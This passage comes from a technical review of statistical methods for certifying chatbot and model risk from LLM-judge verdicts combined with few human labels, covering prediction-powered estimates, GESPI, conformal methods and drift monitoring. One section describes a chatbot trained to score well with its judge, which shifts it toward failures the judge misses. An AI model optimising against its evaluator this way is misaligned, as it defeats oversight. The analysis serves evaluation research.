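Chen and colleagues also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human votes on about 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which covers nearly every possible answer. Those from the weighted estimate were 27 to 30 points wide. However, the comparison doesn't include intervals based on the human votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes per pair of models, the standard formula gives an interval about 25 points wide, so neither judge, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, appears to have helped.

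### Toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies

Feng and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets with δ = 0.05, drawing new samples 1,000 times. They evaluated two small language models as classifiers on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and on a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, counting wrong classifications as failures. On SafeRLHF, they evaluated the chatbot Alpaca-7B and counted unsafe replies as failures. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

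All the methods kept false certifications at about the permitted rate. The error-rate test had considerably more power than a test using human labels alone when the judge was accurate. On the two classification tasks, it also did when the classifier was weak. Prediction-powered tests sometimes had even more power, especially with poor judges on the classification tasks, and typically did on SafeRLHF. No method matched the test with known error rates.

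In simulations with a limit of 25%, some prediction-powered tests did no better than the error-rate test when the judge was very accurate. Chen and colleagues compare estimates of the risk, not tests, so this doesn't contradict their result. The error-rate test multiplies the noise in the false positive rate by 1 − α, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate multiplies it by 1 − R. If the limit is loose and the true risk is far below it, this noise affects the test less than the estimate.

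These experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. One of the classifiers was wrong on 41% of the tweets, whereas a system that fails 5% of the time would give far fewer labelled failures for estimating TPR.

The judge's prompt also mattered. On Jigsaw, Feng and colleagues used two prompts, one describing unsafe comments and one describing safe ones, and counted a flag only if the judge marked the classifier as wrong under both. The combination had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the single prompts they compared it with, and gave the error-rate test more power. They warn against using the calibration labels to choose the judge.

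### Putting limits on the error rates

Users often know something about a judge before they label anything, for example that it caught at least 70% of failures on similar tasks. Such knowledge can enter the prediction-powered estimate only through the choice of weight. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds it to maximum likelihood. The method finds the risk, TPR and FPR that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, with TPR and FPR restricted to set ranges.

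If the user knows both of the judge's error rates exactly, Shen and colleagues' formula gives a label multiplier of 1 + ρ² × N/n. In the running example, the multiplier is about 18, compared with 1.5 when the rates are unknown, so 200 human labels would be as useful as about 3,500.

A wrong assumption about the judge's error rates biases the estimate, and more data does not remove the bias. When failures are rare, almost all the risk of bias comes from the false positive rate (FPR). By the paper's formula, assuming an FPR one percentage point too high makes the chatbot look about 1.2 points safer than it is. The same mistake about the true positive rate (TPR) shifts the estimate by only 0.06 points.

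In their experiments, Shen and colleagues take the ranges from the labelled data rather than from outside knowledge. Each range is a 75% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 75% probability if all values were equally likely beforehand. On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the weighted prediction-powered estimate, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Fitting separate rates for groups of cases with similar judge confidence increased the reduction to about 23% on Jigsaw and more than 30% on SafeRLHF when labels were scarce.

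These gains are in estimation. The method accepts some bias in return for lower variance, and a user would have to allow for that bias before using the result in an upper confidence bound. Shen and colleagues also note that their theory does not cover ranges estimated from the same labels. Feng and colleagues tried adding limits to their test too, and found that the test then missed fewer safe systems, with the largest gains below about 50 labels. The tightest limits were within 1% to 5% of the true rates, which a real user would not know.

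To certify the chatbot, the user needs a lower limit on how often the judge flags acceptable answers, rather than the upper limit people usually have in mind. Suppose the user is sure only that the judge catches at least 70% of failures and flags at most 5% of acceptable answers. The judge might then raise no false alarms, in which case every flag is a real failure and 8.75% flagged means a risk above 8%. If the user is instead sure that the TPR is at least 70% and the FPR is at least 4%, α′ is at least 9.3%. The exact upper bound on the flagged share is 9.1%, so the chatbot passes without any new human labels.

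### Reusing error rates on a new system

The error-rate approach has an advantage when the labelled answers come from a population whose failure rate differs from the one being estimated. Suppose the human labels come from an earlier version of the chatbot that failed 2% of the time, the new version fails 10% of the time, and the judge's error rates have not changed. The judge flags 6.5% of the old answers and 12.5% of the new ones. The prediction-powered estimate for the new version then averages 4.6% at a weight of 0.44 and 8% at full weight, both too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 10%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the judge behaved identically on both samples but the share of correct answers differed.

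They justify assuming constant error rates by noting that evaluators usually apply the same judge and prompt to both samples. But a judge's error rates also depend on what it is judging. A new chatbot may write more fluently, which makes its mistakes harder to spot, or it may add fewer of the harmless caveats that used to trigger false alarms.

Either change can lead to a false certification. Suppose the user keeps the old limit of α′ = 11%, but the judge's false positive rate falls from 5% to 2% on the new chatbot. If the new chatbot fails 10% of the time, the judge flags 9.8% of its answers, and with 10,000 verdicts the user will certify it for the 8% target more than 99% of the time. The user makes this mistake because the judge has become more accurate. If instead the true positive rate falls to 60% and the false positive rate stays at 5%, the user will certify the same chatbot about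 63% of the time.

Fiedler shows how large the resulting errors can be on real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, had a TPR − FPR of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from −64 to +53 points. The weighted prediction-powered estimate, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

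Chen and colleagues also report error rates that vary with the models being compared. For GPT-5.2, TPR − FPR was 0.46 on one pair of models and 0.14 on the other two pairs. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 human votes, so chance could explain much of this variation.

Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each system and reusing error rates only if the two values are close. This check can rule out reuse, but passing it does not establish that reuse is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference between systems included zero for both judges, yet sharing error rates still produced a confident lead of 6 to 9 points for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. The check also requires human labels on the new system, which reuse was supposed to avoid. A user who has a random sample of such labels can use them directly in the weighted estimate.

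Feng and colleagues defend the lower power of their test on the grounds that it shows how the judge behaves, but a user can learn this without accepting the lower power. The same labelled answers give estimates of TPR and FPR whichever method is used for certification, and the user can use those estimates to compare judges, plan the size of the next labelled sample and choose a weight for it.

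## Pooling predicted and human labels under a cap on the risk

Most of the methods so far compare the proxy with humans on the same cases, and they need the unlabelled cases to come from the population the system will meet. But a developer may have extra data, such as thousands of questions written by a language model or test results from a different chatbot, without knowing how closely they resemble the cases the system will meet. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for using such data, called GESPI. The user treats the extra data as real and accepts a slightly higher limit on the error rate in advance. The error rate then stays under that limit however misleading the extra data are. Bashari and colleagues call all such data synthetic, including real data from a related source.

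### Three runs of the same method

GESPI wraps around an existing method that already guarantees an error rate. For conformal risk control, this rate is the expected risk, with limit α. For a certification test it is the failure probability, δ. The steps for a limit of α are:

1. Run the base method on the human-labelled data at level α.
2. Run it on the same data at a looser level, α + ε, with ε fixed in advance. This is the guardrail run.
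3. Run it at level α on the human-labelled and synthetic data together.
4. Combine the three results.

Suppose the method returns a prediction set for each case x, a set of possible labels that should contain the true one. The combined set is

C(x) = C_base(x) ∩ [C_pooled(x) ∪ C_guardrail(x)].

For a certification test, with δ in place of α, the rule is

certify if the base test passes, or if the pooled test and the guardrail test both pass.

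A looser level gives smaller sets and easier tests, so anything that passes the base test also passes the guardrail test. For tests, GESPI therefore takes a majority vote among the three runs. When each run produces a threshold, GESPI uses the middle one.

The cap for tests takes two lines to prove. Whichever part of the rule leads to certification, the guardrail test has passed. Therefore

P(certify an unsafe system) ≤ P(the guardrail test passes) ≤ δ + ε.

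This proof does not depend on the synthetic data, so the user can filter them or tune the judge on the same human labels. Bashari and colleagues point out that the cap holds even when the labels are reused this way, which would bias the corrected estimate. The user can also replace the pooled run with any other procedure, such as the weighted prediction-powered estimate with a normal approximation. The cap then holds in finite samples, which the approximation alone does not guarantee.

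### Why the user has to give up ε

Bashari and colleagues show that synthetic data can't add power if the failure probability must stay at δ whatever the synthetic data are like. A procedure with this stricter guarantee must meet it even when the source of synthetic data always produces the same dataset. With that dataset fixed, the procedure is just a test on the human labels with failure probability δ, so it can't have more power than the best such test. For yes-or-no losses, the best such test is the exact binomial test, with a random draw to settle borderline counts.

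The corrected estimate avoids this limit by assuming a common population. GESPI requires no assumptions about the synthetic data, but its risk guarantee is looser by ε.

Bashari and colleagues describe ε as an "admission cost" and suggest making it proportional to the original level, for instance 0.2 or 0.5 times as large. For a version without the base run, they bound the error rate by

α + min(ε, c × d),

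where c is the largest possible loss. The distance d measures how differently the pooled run's losses would be distributed if the real cases also came from the synthetic source. If the two sources match, d is zero and the user pays nothing in error rate.

They also suggest first comparing the average loss on the real and synthetic data, and ignoring the synthetic data if the two differ significantly. With a small human sample, this check can detect only large differences. If humans find failures in 5% of 200 answers and a judge reports a 3% failure rate, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the check would usually miss it.

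### A judge that exaggerates and one that misses failures

In the running example, the user wants to certify a chatbot for an 8% target with δ = 0.1, using 200 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from a judge. Let ε be 0.05. The base test allows 10 failures among the 200 human-labelled answers, and the guardrail test allows 11. The pooled test allows about 780 failures among all 10,200 answers, or 7.6%.

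The judge can therefore change the decision only when the humans find exactly 11 failures. That happens 11.7% of the time for a "safe" chatbot, which has a 5% failure rate, and 4.8% of the time for an "unsafe" one, which has a failure rate just over 8%. The table shows the results for four judges.

| Judge | Share flagged, safe / unsafe | Pooled test alone certifies unsafe chatbot | GESPI certifies safe chatbot | GESPI certifies unsafe chatbot |
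|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human labels only) | – | – | 58% | 6.9% |
| Running example (TPR 80%, FPR 5%) | 8.75% / 11% | almost never | 58% | 6.9% |
| Misses two in five failures, no false alarms | 3% / 4.8% | almost always | 70% | 11.7% |
| TPR 80%, FPR 1% | 4.95% / 7.3% | 89% | 70% | 11.3% |
| Always right | 5% / 8% | 10% | 70% | 7.5% |

The judge in the running example overcounts failures, so even the safe chatbot fails the pooled test. The judge then doesn't help, but it does no harm because the base test still determines the result. With the judge that misses two in five failures, almost everything passes the pooled test, and only the guardrail test limits the damage.

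The judge with a 1% false positive rate looks unbiased on the safe chatbot, where its false alarms and missed failures nearly cancel. On the unsafe chatbot, its missed failures outnumber its false alarms, and the pooled test alone would certify that chatbot 89% of the time. A user who checked the judge's average only on a safe system would therefore not detect this bias.

The corrected estimate removes a constant bias, such as 0.2 added to every loss, but pooling keeps it. With that bias, the chatbot appears to fail 25% of the time under pooling and does not pass the pooled test. Even the judge in the running example, which does not help GESPI here, improves the corrected estimate at the best weight.

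One advantage of pooling for certification is that the synthetic data don't need to have the right failure rate, as long as their rate is on the right side of the limit. Bashari and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated test of whether a success rate exceeds 50%, using 50 real and 500 synthetic results. The true rate was 60% and the synthetic rate only 55%, yet GESPI had almost as much power as the guardrail test. When the true rate was 50% and the synthetic rate was higher, GESPI made more errors than the base test but stayed within the cap.

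The guardrail also limits the benefit. Even a judge that is always right raises power only to 70%, whereas 10,200 human labels would certify the safe chatbot almost every time. A user who accepted a failure probability of 15% could get the same 70% from human labels alone. A good judge helps by blocking most of the extra false certifications that this looser test would allow, which is why the last row of the table has 7.5% instead of 11.7%.

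### Fifteen photographs per class

GESPI helps most when there are slightly too few human labels to calibrate at the original level. In one experiment, Bashari and colleagues built prediction sets for ImageNet photographs, calibrating separately for each of 30 classes. Each class had 15 real photographs and 1,000 images from FLUX, an image generator. The target for coverage, the share of sets that contain the true class, was at least 95%, with ε = 2%.

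As in the earlier ImageNet test, more likely labels get lower scores, and each set contains the labels with scores up to a cut-off. The base method, split conformal prediction, sets the cut-off at the k-th smallest score of the true labels in the calibration sample, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 15 photographs and α = 5%, k is 16, but there are only 15 scores, so the set has to contain every label. At 7%, k is 15 and the cut-off is the largest score, which gives an expected coverage of 15/16, or 93.75%. An ε of 1% would not have helped, because k would still be 16.

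| Class | Real images only | Synthetic images only | Guardrail run | GESPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral (a butterfly) | 100% | 0.2% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Beaver | 100% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| American robin | 100% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Barracouta (a fish) | 100% | 99.9% | 95.3% | 99.9% |

The direction of the error matters here too. These figures suggest that the generated butterflies were much easier to classify than the real ones, so the synthetic cut-off was far too low and only the guardrail kept coverage near 94%. For the fish, the generated images made the cut-off too high, and GESPI's coverage stayed near 100%. Looking at the images doesn't reveal such problems. The generated Siberian huskies look realistic, but sets calibrated on them alone contained the true class only about 60% of the time.

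### Withholding parts of a protein structure

AlphaFold 2 gives each residue, or link in a protein's chain, a predicted position and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Bashari and colleagues tuned a threshold on this score and withheld the predicted position of every residue that scored below it. The loss for a protein is the share of all its residues whose predicted positions are kept but are off by more than 3 ångströms. They used conformal risk control as the base method, so the guarantee applies to the expected loss.

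The real data were 38 proteins with experimentally determined structures from CASP-14, a structure prediction contest. In each of ten trials, the researchers calibrated on 10 proteins and tested on the rest.

The researchers built their synthetic data from the related protein sequences that AlphaFold looks up in large databases when it makes a prediction. They took up to 1,000 of these sequences, using only those found for the calibration proteins, and downloaded their predicted structures. Nobody knows the true structures of these related proteins, so the researchers used AlphaFold's estimates of its own errors in place of the true errors. They also dropped any protein for which the estimated error exceeded 3 ångströms in more than half of its residues.

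They ran the experiment with targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, each with ε = 5%. Calibration on the real proteins alone met the targets but withheld many more residues than necessary. GESPI withheld fewer, with an average risk close to the target, and its risk varied less between trials than the guardrail run's.

The arithmetic of conformal risk control explains most of the gain. The method assumes that the next, unseen protein has the largest possible loss, B, which the researchers set to 0.5 instead of 1. With 10 observed proteins and a 5% target, all 11 losses can total at most 0.55, which leaves 0.05 for the observed proteins, an average of 0.5% each. At the guardrail level of 10%, their average can reach 6%. The pooled run has more than 1,000 observed proteins, so the unseen protein's assumed loss takes up little of the allowed total, and the observed average can be almost 5%.

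Without the assumption that AlphaFold never misplaces more than half of a protein's residues, B would be 1. Ten proteins would then be too few to certify any threshold for a 5% target, because 1/11 is already 9.1%. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which the researchers justify by AlphaFold's general accuracy.

The protein T1029, for which AlphaFold's prediction is only partly accurate, illustrates the results at a 5% target and a 10% cap. Calibration on real data alone withheld all of its residues, whereas GESPI withheld 85.6%, with a loss of about 7%. The loss is a share of all residues, so roughly half of the 14.4% that GESPI accepted were wrong. This doesn't break the guarantee, which limits the average loss over proteins but not the error rate among accepted residues.

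T1078 is a better case for GESPI. AlphaFold's prediction for this protein is highly accurate, and GESPI withheld about 48% of the residues, compared with about 91% for the base method. Neither method accepted a residue with a large error.

### Comparing reasoning models on 15 questions

Bashari and colleagues also tested whether one language model beats another on AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions. They used 15 of these questions at a time, with 100 questions from OlympiadBench as synthetic data. The OlympiadBench questions had verified answers, so the only doubt was whether results on them carry over to AIME25.

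The base method was a sign test, which ignores questions where both models are right or both are wrong and checks whether one model is right on more than half of the rest. The failure probability was 5% and ε was 2%. The power of such a test grows at most in proportion to its failure probability, so GESPI could multiply the power by no more than 7/5, or 1.4.

The first comparison used one 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which answered each question several times and took a majority vote. GESPI detected the advantage of 64 answers over 1, 4 or 8 more often than the base test did, and about as often as the guardrail test. No method gave much evidence that 64 answers were better than 16, which would need only a quarter of the compute. GESPI also had more power in two comparisons between different small models.

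The researchers estimated how often each method reached a false conclusion by shuffling the two models' answers at random, so that neither model had an advantage. GESPI's error rate stayed near 5%, while the guardrail test's was about 7%. Shuffled answers are an easy case, because the synthetic data don't favour the wrong conclusion.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether part of an image model responded differently to two groups of objects. It did not, but generated images showed a difference, so a test on those images alone had a very high error rate. GESPI made errors about as often as the guardrail test, as the theory predicts.

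### Mapping real scores to synthetic ones

GESPI grew out of a method for prediction sets only, which Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, call SPI. It doesn't pool the data. Instead, it translates each real score into a synthetic one:

1. For each rank that a new score could have among the real scores, compute a window of synthetic scores. If real and synthetic scores had the same distribution, the score with that rank would fall inside the window with probability at least 1 − β.
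2. For each candidate label, find the rank of its score among the real ones. Replace the score with the nearest synthetic score in the window that is not above it. If the score lies outside the window, use the nearer end of the window.
3. Include the label if the replaced score is at or below the usual conformal cut-off for the synthetic data.

This is equivalent to a much simpler rule. The user computes the cut-off from the synthetic scores and, if it lies outside the range between two particular real scores, moves it to the nearer of the two. The ranks of those two scores depend only on α, β and the sample sizes.

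SPI's coverage can fall below the target, but only to a floor that the user can compute in advance. With 15 real images, 1,000 synthetic ones, a 95% target and β = 0.4 (the value used in the experiments), the floor is 15/16, or 93.75%. This equals the guardrail's expected coverage in the ImageNet experiment above, where the two methods performed similarly. With fewer synthetic images, GESPI came closer to the target because it also uses the real images in the pooled run.

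A second theorem shows that coverage stays close to the target when the two score distributions match, but the theorem allows a deviation of β. At β = 0.4, this permits coverage as low as 55%, so the floor is the more useful result.

SPI can also use old real data as its synthetic data. In a test on a US survey of medical spending, the researchers used an earlier group of participants as synthetic data and only 15 people per age group from a later one. Coverage was close to the 90% target.

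### Borrowing corrections from similar cases

*Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SemiCP, which pools real scores with estimated ones and adds no guardrail. The method needs unlabelled cases from the same population. Scoring each of these with the classifier's most likely label would give scores that are too low, because labels with higher predicted probability get lower nonconformity scores. The cut-off would then also be too low, and the prediction sets would miss the true label too often.

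To correct for this, SemiCP looks for the labelled case whose most likely label has the closest score. It adds that case's error to the estimate:

estimated score = score of the likely label + (true score − score of the likely label, both for the matched case).

This resembles the corrected estimate, except that each unlabelled case gets its own correction instead of a shared average. With 20 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled cases, each labelled case supplies the correction for 200 others on average, so its peculiarities are repeated many times. Adding more unlabelled data cannot average them out.

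Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage can differ from the target by an amount that depends on how far the estimated score distribution is from the true one at the cut-off. They show that, under some regularity assumptions, this difference shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows, but the difference has no cap for a given sample.

The method made coverage more stable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, calibration with 10 labelled images missed the target coverage by 6.4 percentage points on average, in either direction. Adding 4,000 unlabelled images reduced this to 1.1 points. On ImageNet, with 50 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled images, the average deviation across ten classifiers fell only from 3.3 to 2.1 points.

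### Keeping some human labels for the last step

The methods above aim for the right coverage on average over all cases, so they can meet a 90% target while covering 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses synthetic labels and a cut-off that varies with the input to even out such differences.

The method splits the human-labelled cases into two parts. The first part is used to train a model of how the cut-off should vary. The training objective has the same form as the prediction-powered estimate, with the training loss in place of the risk. The second part, which is kept out of training, determines a single number that the user adds to the cut-off for every input.

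Average coverage is guaranteed never to fall below the target, whatever the quality of the synthetic labels, and no ε is needed. If bad synthetic labels make every cut-off too low by the same amount, the final number rises by that amount and the sets don't change. The guarantee applies only to average coverage, and the evidence for coverage on particular kinds of input is empirical.

On eight public regression datasets, Chen and Li measured the squared gap between actual and target coverage within 30 groups of similar cases. Adding synthetic labels from a separately trained model reduced this gap on seven of the datasets, including by more than half on diamond prices. On the eighth, a wave-energy farm dataset with 49 outputs to predict at once, the gap grew by about a fifth. SPI had a larger gap than ordinary split conformal prediction on all eight datasets, and the matching method of Zhou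 and colleagues had a larger gap on four. Neither method is designed to vary the cut-off between inputs, so these results are little evidence of how well they work for their intended purpose.

Chen and Li also tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies that people rated from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They trained the cut-off on 100 replies with both human and model ratings and 400 more with only model ratings, then used a separate 400 with human ratings for the final step. Ratings from one language model reduced the gap by 24.6%, and ratings from another that cost about three times as much reduced it by 39.9%.

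The more expensive model's ratings had a mean error of 0.85 points against the human ratings, compared with 0.71 for the cheaper model's. But the more expensive model was better at identifying the replies that the base model had predicted badly enough to fall outside the prediction set, and the cut-off depends on exactly those replies.

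## What the guarantees assume

A poor judge cannot raise the chance of certifying an unsafe system above δ, but a badly chosen sample or a wrong human label can. To get from the data to the claim that the chatbot fails on at most 8% of questions, the user needs five premises:

1. The human-labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet.
2. The unlabelled cases come from the same population.
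3. Nobody used the calibration labels to train, prompt or select the proxy.
4. The system, its users and the judge stay as they were during calibration.
5. The human labels are correct.

Calibration with human labels alone requires random sampling, stable conditions and correct labels. Using a proxy adds the other two assumptions. Song and colleagues call the assumptions about sampling and about the proxy's independence "largely untestable in practice", so the user has to collect the data in a way that makes them hold.

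### Labelling only what users complain about

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and the team labels only answers that users complained about. Users complain about 30% of the bad answers and 2% of the good ones. Among 10,000 answers, that makes 150 justified complaints and 190 unjustified ones, so 44% of the labelled answers are failures. The judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers lower the estimated risk only to 31% at a weight of 0.44 and 15% at full weight, so the chatbot fails a test it should pass.

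The same complaints can also make the chatbot look too safe. If the team counts every answer without a complaint as good, it divides the 150 confirmed failures by all 10,000 answers and reports a risk of 1.5%. But a patient who gets a fluent answer with the wrong dose usually has no reason to complain.

This can be fixed by also drawing a random sample from the answers without complaints and weighting each label by the inverse of its known sampling probability. Oversampling complaints then no longer biases the estimate, but it can make it less precise. With 100 labels on complaints and 100 on other answers, the standard error without a judge is 1.8 percentage points. Drawing all 200 at random from the full set of answers gives 1.5, because 350 of the 500 failures are among the answers nobody complained about.

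When labels already exist but nobody recorded the sampling probabilities, *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) weights each labelled case by the odds that a case with the same visible features is unlabelled. Suppose questions about drug doses make up a fifth of the traffic but half of the 200 labelled cases, and the chatbot fails on 13% of the labelled dose questions and 3% of the other labelled cases. The plain average of the labels is 8%. For each labelled case, there are 20 unlabelled ones among dose questions and 80 among other questions. With weights of 20 and 80, the average is 5%.

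The guarantees hold only if the labelled dose questions fail as often as the unlabelled ones. Labelling the answers that users complain about breaks this condition, since users are more likely to complain about bad answers. Song and colleagues simulated this kind of selection by making expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a known price. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that used only the labels.

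The correction can also make estimates less accurate when the human sample is skewed. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested prediction-powered estimates on unrepresentative samples of human participants, across three psychology tasks and 16 kinds of skew. On average, the corrected estimates had larger errors than estimates from the human data alone, regardless of the share of participants used for calibration.

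### An unlabelled pool that is too easy

Now suppose the 200 labelled answers are a fair sample of the chatbot's traffic, but the 10,000 unlabelled ones come from an old set of easier questions, on which the chatbot fails 2% of the time. The judge has the same error rates on both. It flags 2% × 80% + 98% × 5% = 6.5% of the pool, compared with 8.75% of the labelled answers. The difference between the judge's two averages should have an expected value of zero, and now it doesn't:

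bias = w × (TPR − FPR) × (failure rate in the pool − true risk) = w × 0.75 × (−3 points).

At full weight the estimate averages 2.75% instead of 5%. At a weight of 0.44 it averages 4.0%.

The same three-point gap is more dangerous near the limit. If the chatbot's risk is just above 8% and it fails on 5% of the pool, the normal approximation gives a 27% chance of certifying it at a weight of 0.44 and about 50% at full weight, although the user allowed only 10%. With ten times as many cases of both kinds, the 27% rises to 79%, because the margin for sampling error shrinks while the bias stays the same.

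Comparing the judge's averages on the two samples would usually miss this mismatch, because the gap of 2.25 points is little more than one standard error with 200 labelled answers. It is safer to draw one random sample from the traffic, run the judge on all of it, and pick cases for human labelling at random from it, so that both samples come from the same population. A user who has to work with a doubtful pool can lower the weight, or use GESPI and accept its looser limit.

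A similar mismatch arises when a user reuses labels from an old system to certify a new one. *OTROPE* (2026) states that the full-weight estimate stays unbiased only if the proxy's average error is the same on both systems. Reweighting the old answers to resemble the new ones works badly for text. The weight of an old answer is the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. Each probability is a product over all the answer's tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the new model gives every token of a 300-token answer a 2% higher probability than the old model does, the weight is 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380. A few answers then dominate the average. It is simpler to have the new system write fresh answers and then have people label some of them.

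### Reusing the labels that built the judge

Double-dipping can happen merely through choosing among judge prompts. Suppose 10 of the 200 labelled answers are failures, and a developer uses them to compare 20 prompts that each catch 80% of failures. If the prompts err independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them catches all ten. The developer keeps that prompt, and the correction then contains no missed failures, although the judge still misses a fifth of those in the pool. At full weight, this lowers the risk estimate by about one percentage point. (Selecting for few false alarms would raise the estimate instead, which is safe but wasteful.)

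Song and colleagues used a house-price model to measure the effect of reusing training labels for inference. When 1,000 of the model's 2,000 training labels were reused, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time for three of the four regression coefficients. When the same 1,000 labels were part of a training set of 24,000, coverage stayed close to 90%.

The simplest fix is to split the labels, building the judge on one part and calibrating on the other. As with choosing the proxy weight, setting aside 50 of the 200 labels reduces power unless the judge improves enough to compensate.

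Cross-prediction, the method of Zrnic and Candès introduced earlier, avoids this cost by building K versions of the judge, each without one part of the labels. The estimate is

R̂ is the average of L̃ over the N unlabelled cases and all K versions, plus the average of L − L̃ over the n labelled cases, where L̃ for each labelled case comes from the version that did not use that case.

With K = 10, the user has to build ten judges and collect 100,000 verdicts instead of 10,000. These judges also share most of their training data, so exact bounds do not apply, and Zrnic and Candès rely on a normal approximation. They used satellite images and between 319 and 957 labelled plots to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either splitting the labels or using the labels alone. But when Song and colleagues used a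 weak predictor of house prices, the intervals were about as wide as those from the labels alone, and sometimes wider.

Cross-prediction suits judges that software trains or tunes, because the software can repeat the process with a tenth of the labels held out. A developer who read all 200 labelled answers while writing a prompt can't rewrite it as if they had never seen the held-out ones, so a judge with a hand-written prompt needs separate labels for calibration. A judge also needs separate labels if the existing ones come from a public dataset that may have been in its training data.

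Panels of judges need still more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) divides the label budget between ordering the judges, fitting rules that combine their verdicts, and choosing among the fitted rules. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, far too many to estimate a failure rate for each from 200 labels. In 16 of 20 comparisons on real data, simple rules for combining the judges' scores had a lower error than a table of all verdict combinations, and 11 of the 20 differences were statistically clear. Certifying a system with the chosen panel would require another set of labels.

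### Changes after calibration

A certificate describes the chatbot and its traffic at the time of calibration. If users start asking about a newly approved drug, the risk can rise even if the software doesn't change.

Updating the judge does the most harm partway through calibration. Suppose the provider updates it after it has marked the 200 labelled answers but before it marks the other 10,000, and its false positive rate falls from 5% to 2%. The judge then flags 5.9% of the unlabelled answers, and the full-weight estimate averages 2.15% instead of 5%. Using the same version of the judge for every answer prevents this. After deployment, updates to the judge no longer matter, but updates to the model that computes the safety score do, because a threshold of 0.8 may then let through different answers.

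Training the chatbot to score well with the judge is a harder case, because it favours failures that the judge misses. Suppose that after this training the chatbot fails on 10% of questions, and the judge catches only 20% of the failures and flags 1% of the acceptable answers. The flagged share drops from 8.75% to 2.9%, which looks like a large improvement. If the team combines the new verdicts with the 200 old labels, the estimate averages 2.4% at a weight of 0.44 and an impossible −0.85% at full weight. Fresh labels on the new chatbot's answers make the estimate unbiased again, but this judge would no longer reduce the number of labels needed by much.

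*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) makes such a check routine. The user calibrates the judge on a small set of trusted labels, then collects a few fresh labels for each new system and tests whether the calibrated judge's average error is still zero. In the example, the average of L − L̃ moves from −3.75 to +7.1 points. Fifty fresh labels would probably reveal a change that large but would usually miss a change of three points.

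### Monitoring with occasional labels

When drift is gradual, labels are needed throughout deployment. In their 2025 work on sets of plausible labels, Csillag and colleagues used whatever labels arrived to monitor a model that predicts forest type. A second model predicted the first one's losses, and the researchers used the occasional labels to keep adjusting a set of plausible losses for each unlabelled case. When they gradually made the cases harder, their betting test raised an alarm much sooner than one that used only the labels.

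*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a separate test for each candidate threshold and marks it as unreliable once there is enough evidence that its risk is too high. An operator can then move to a stricter threshold instead of switching the system off.

The corrected estimate can be used for monitoring too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, raise an alarm when

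lower bound on the average risk since deployment > upper bound on the original risk + tolerance.

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, no matter how inaccurate the proxy is. The user may learn the proxy weight from earlier time steps.

In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. Each step supplied one true label and 15 proxy labels, with δ = 0.25. The model's average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the proxy and step 530 without it, so the proxy shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. Better proxies helped more, and with GPT-4.1 and a learned weight, the average alarm came at step 450.

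A monitor that tracks the average since deployment reacts slowly after a long good record. If the chatbot fails 5% of the time for 1,000 steps and 15% from then on, its average takes another 430 steps to pass 8%, and the statistical delay adds to that. Zhang and colleagues aim to detect lasting deterioration and leave sudden violations to other methods.

In monitoring, δ also has a different meaning. It limits false alarms but not missed alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the chatbot is still below its risk limit. A user who needs to show that must recertify the chatbot on new labels.

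### When a better label exists

All of these methods compute the loss from a human label and treat it as the truth. Feng and colleagues, for instance, assume that the question and the answer together determine one correct verdict. To see what happens when reviewers make mistakes, write H for the loss computed from the human label and keep L for the true loss. Then

R = E[H] + E[L − H].

The calibration data contain no information about the second term. The prediction-powered estimate has expected value E[H], and more proxy labels only bring it closer to that value. Suppose the chatbot fails 10% of the time, the reviewers miss three in ten failures and raise no false alarms, and the judge is always right. The judge flags 10% of answers and the reviewers flag 7%, so at full weight the correction lowers the judge's correct estimate by three points. With enough data, the user will almost certainly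 certify that this chatbot meets the 8% target.

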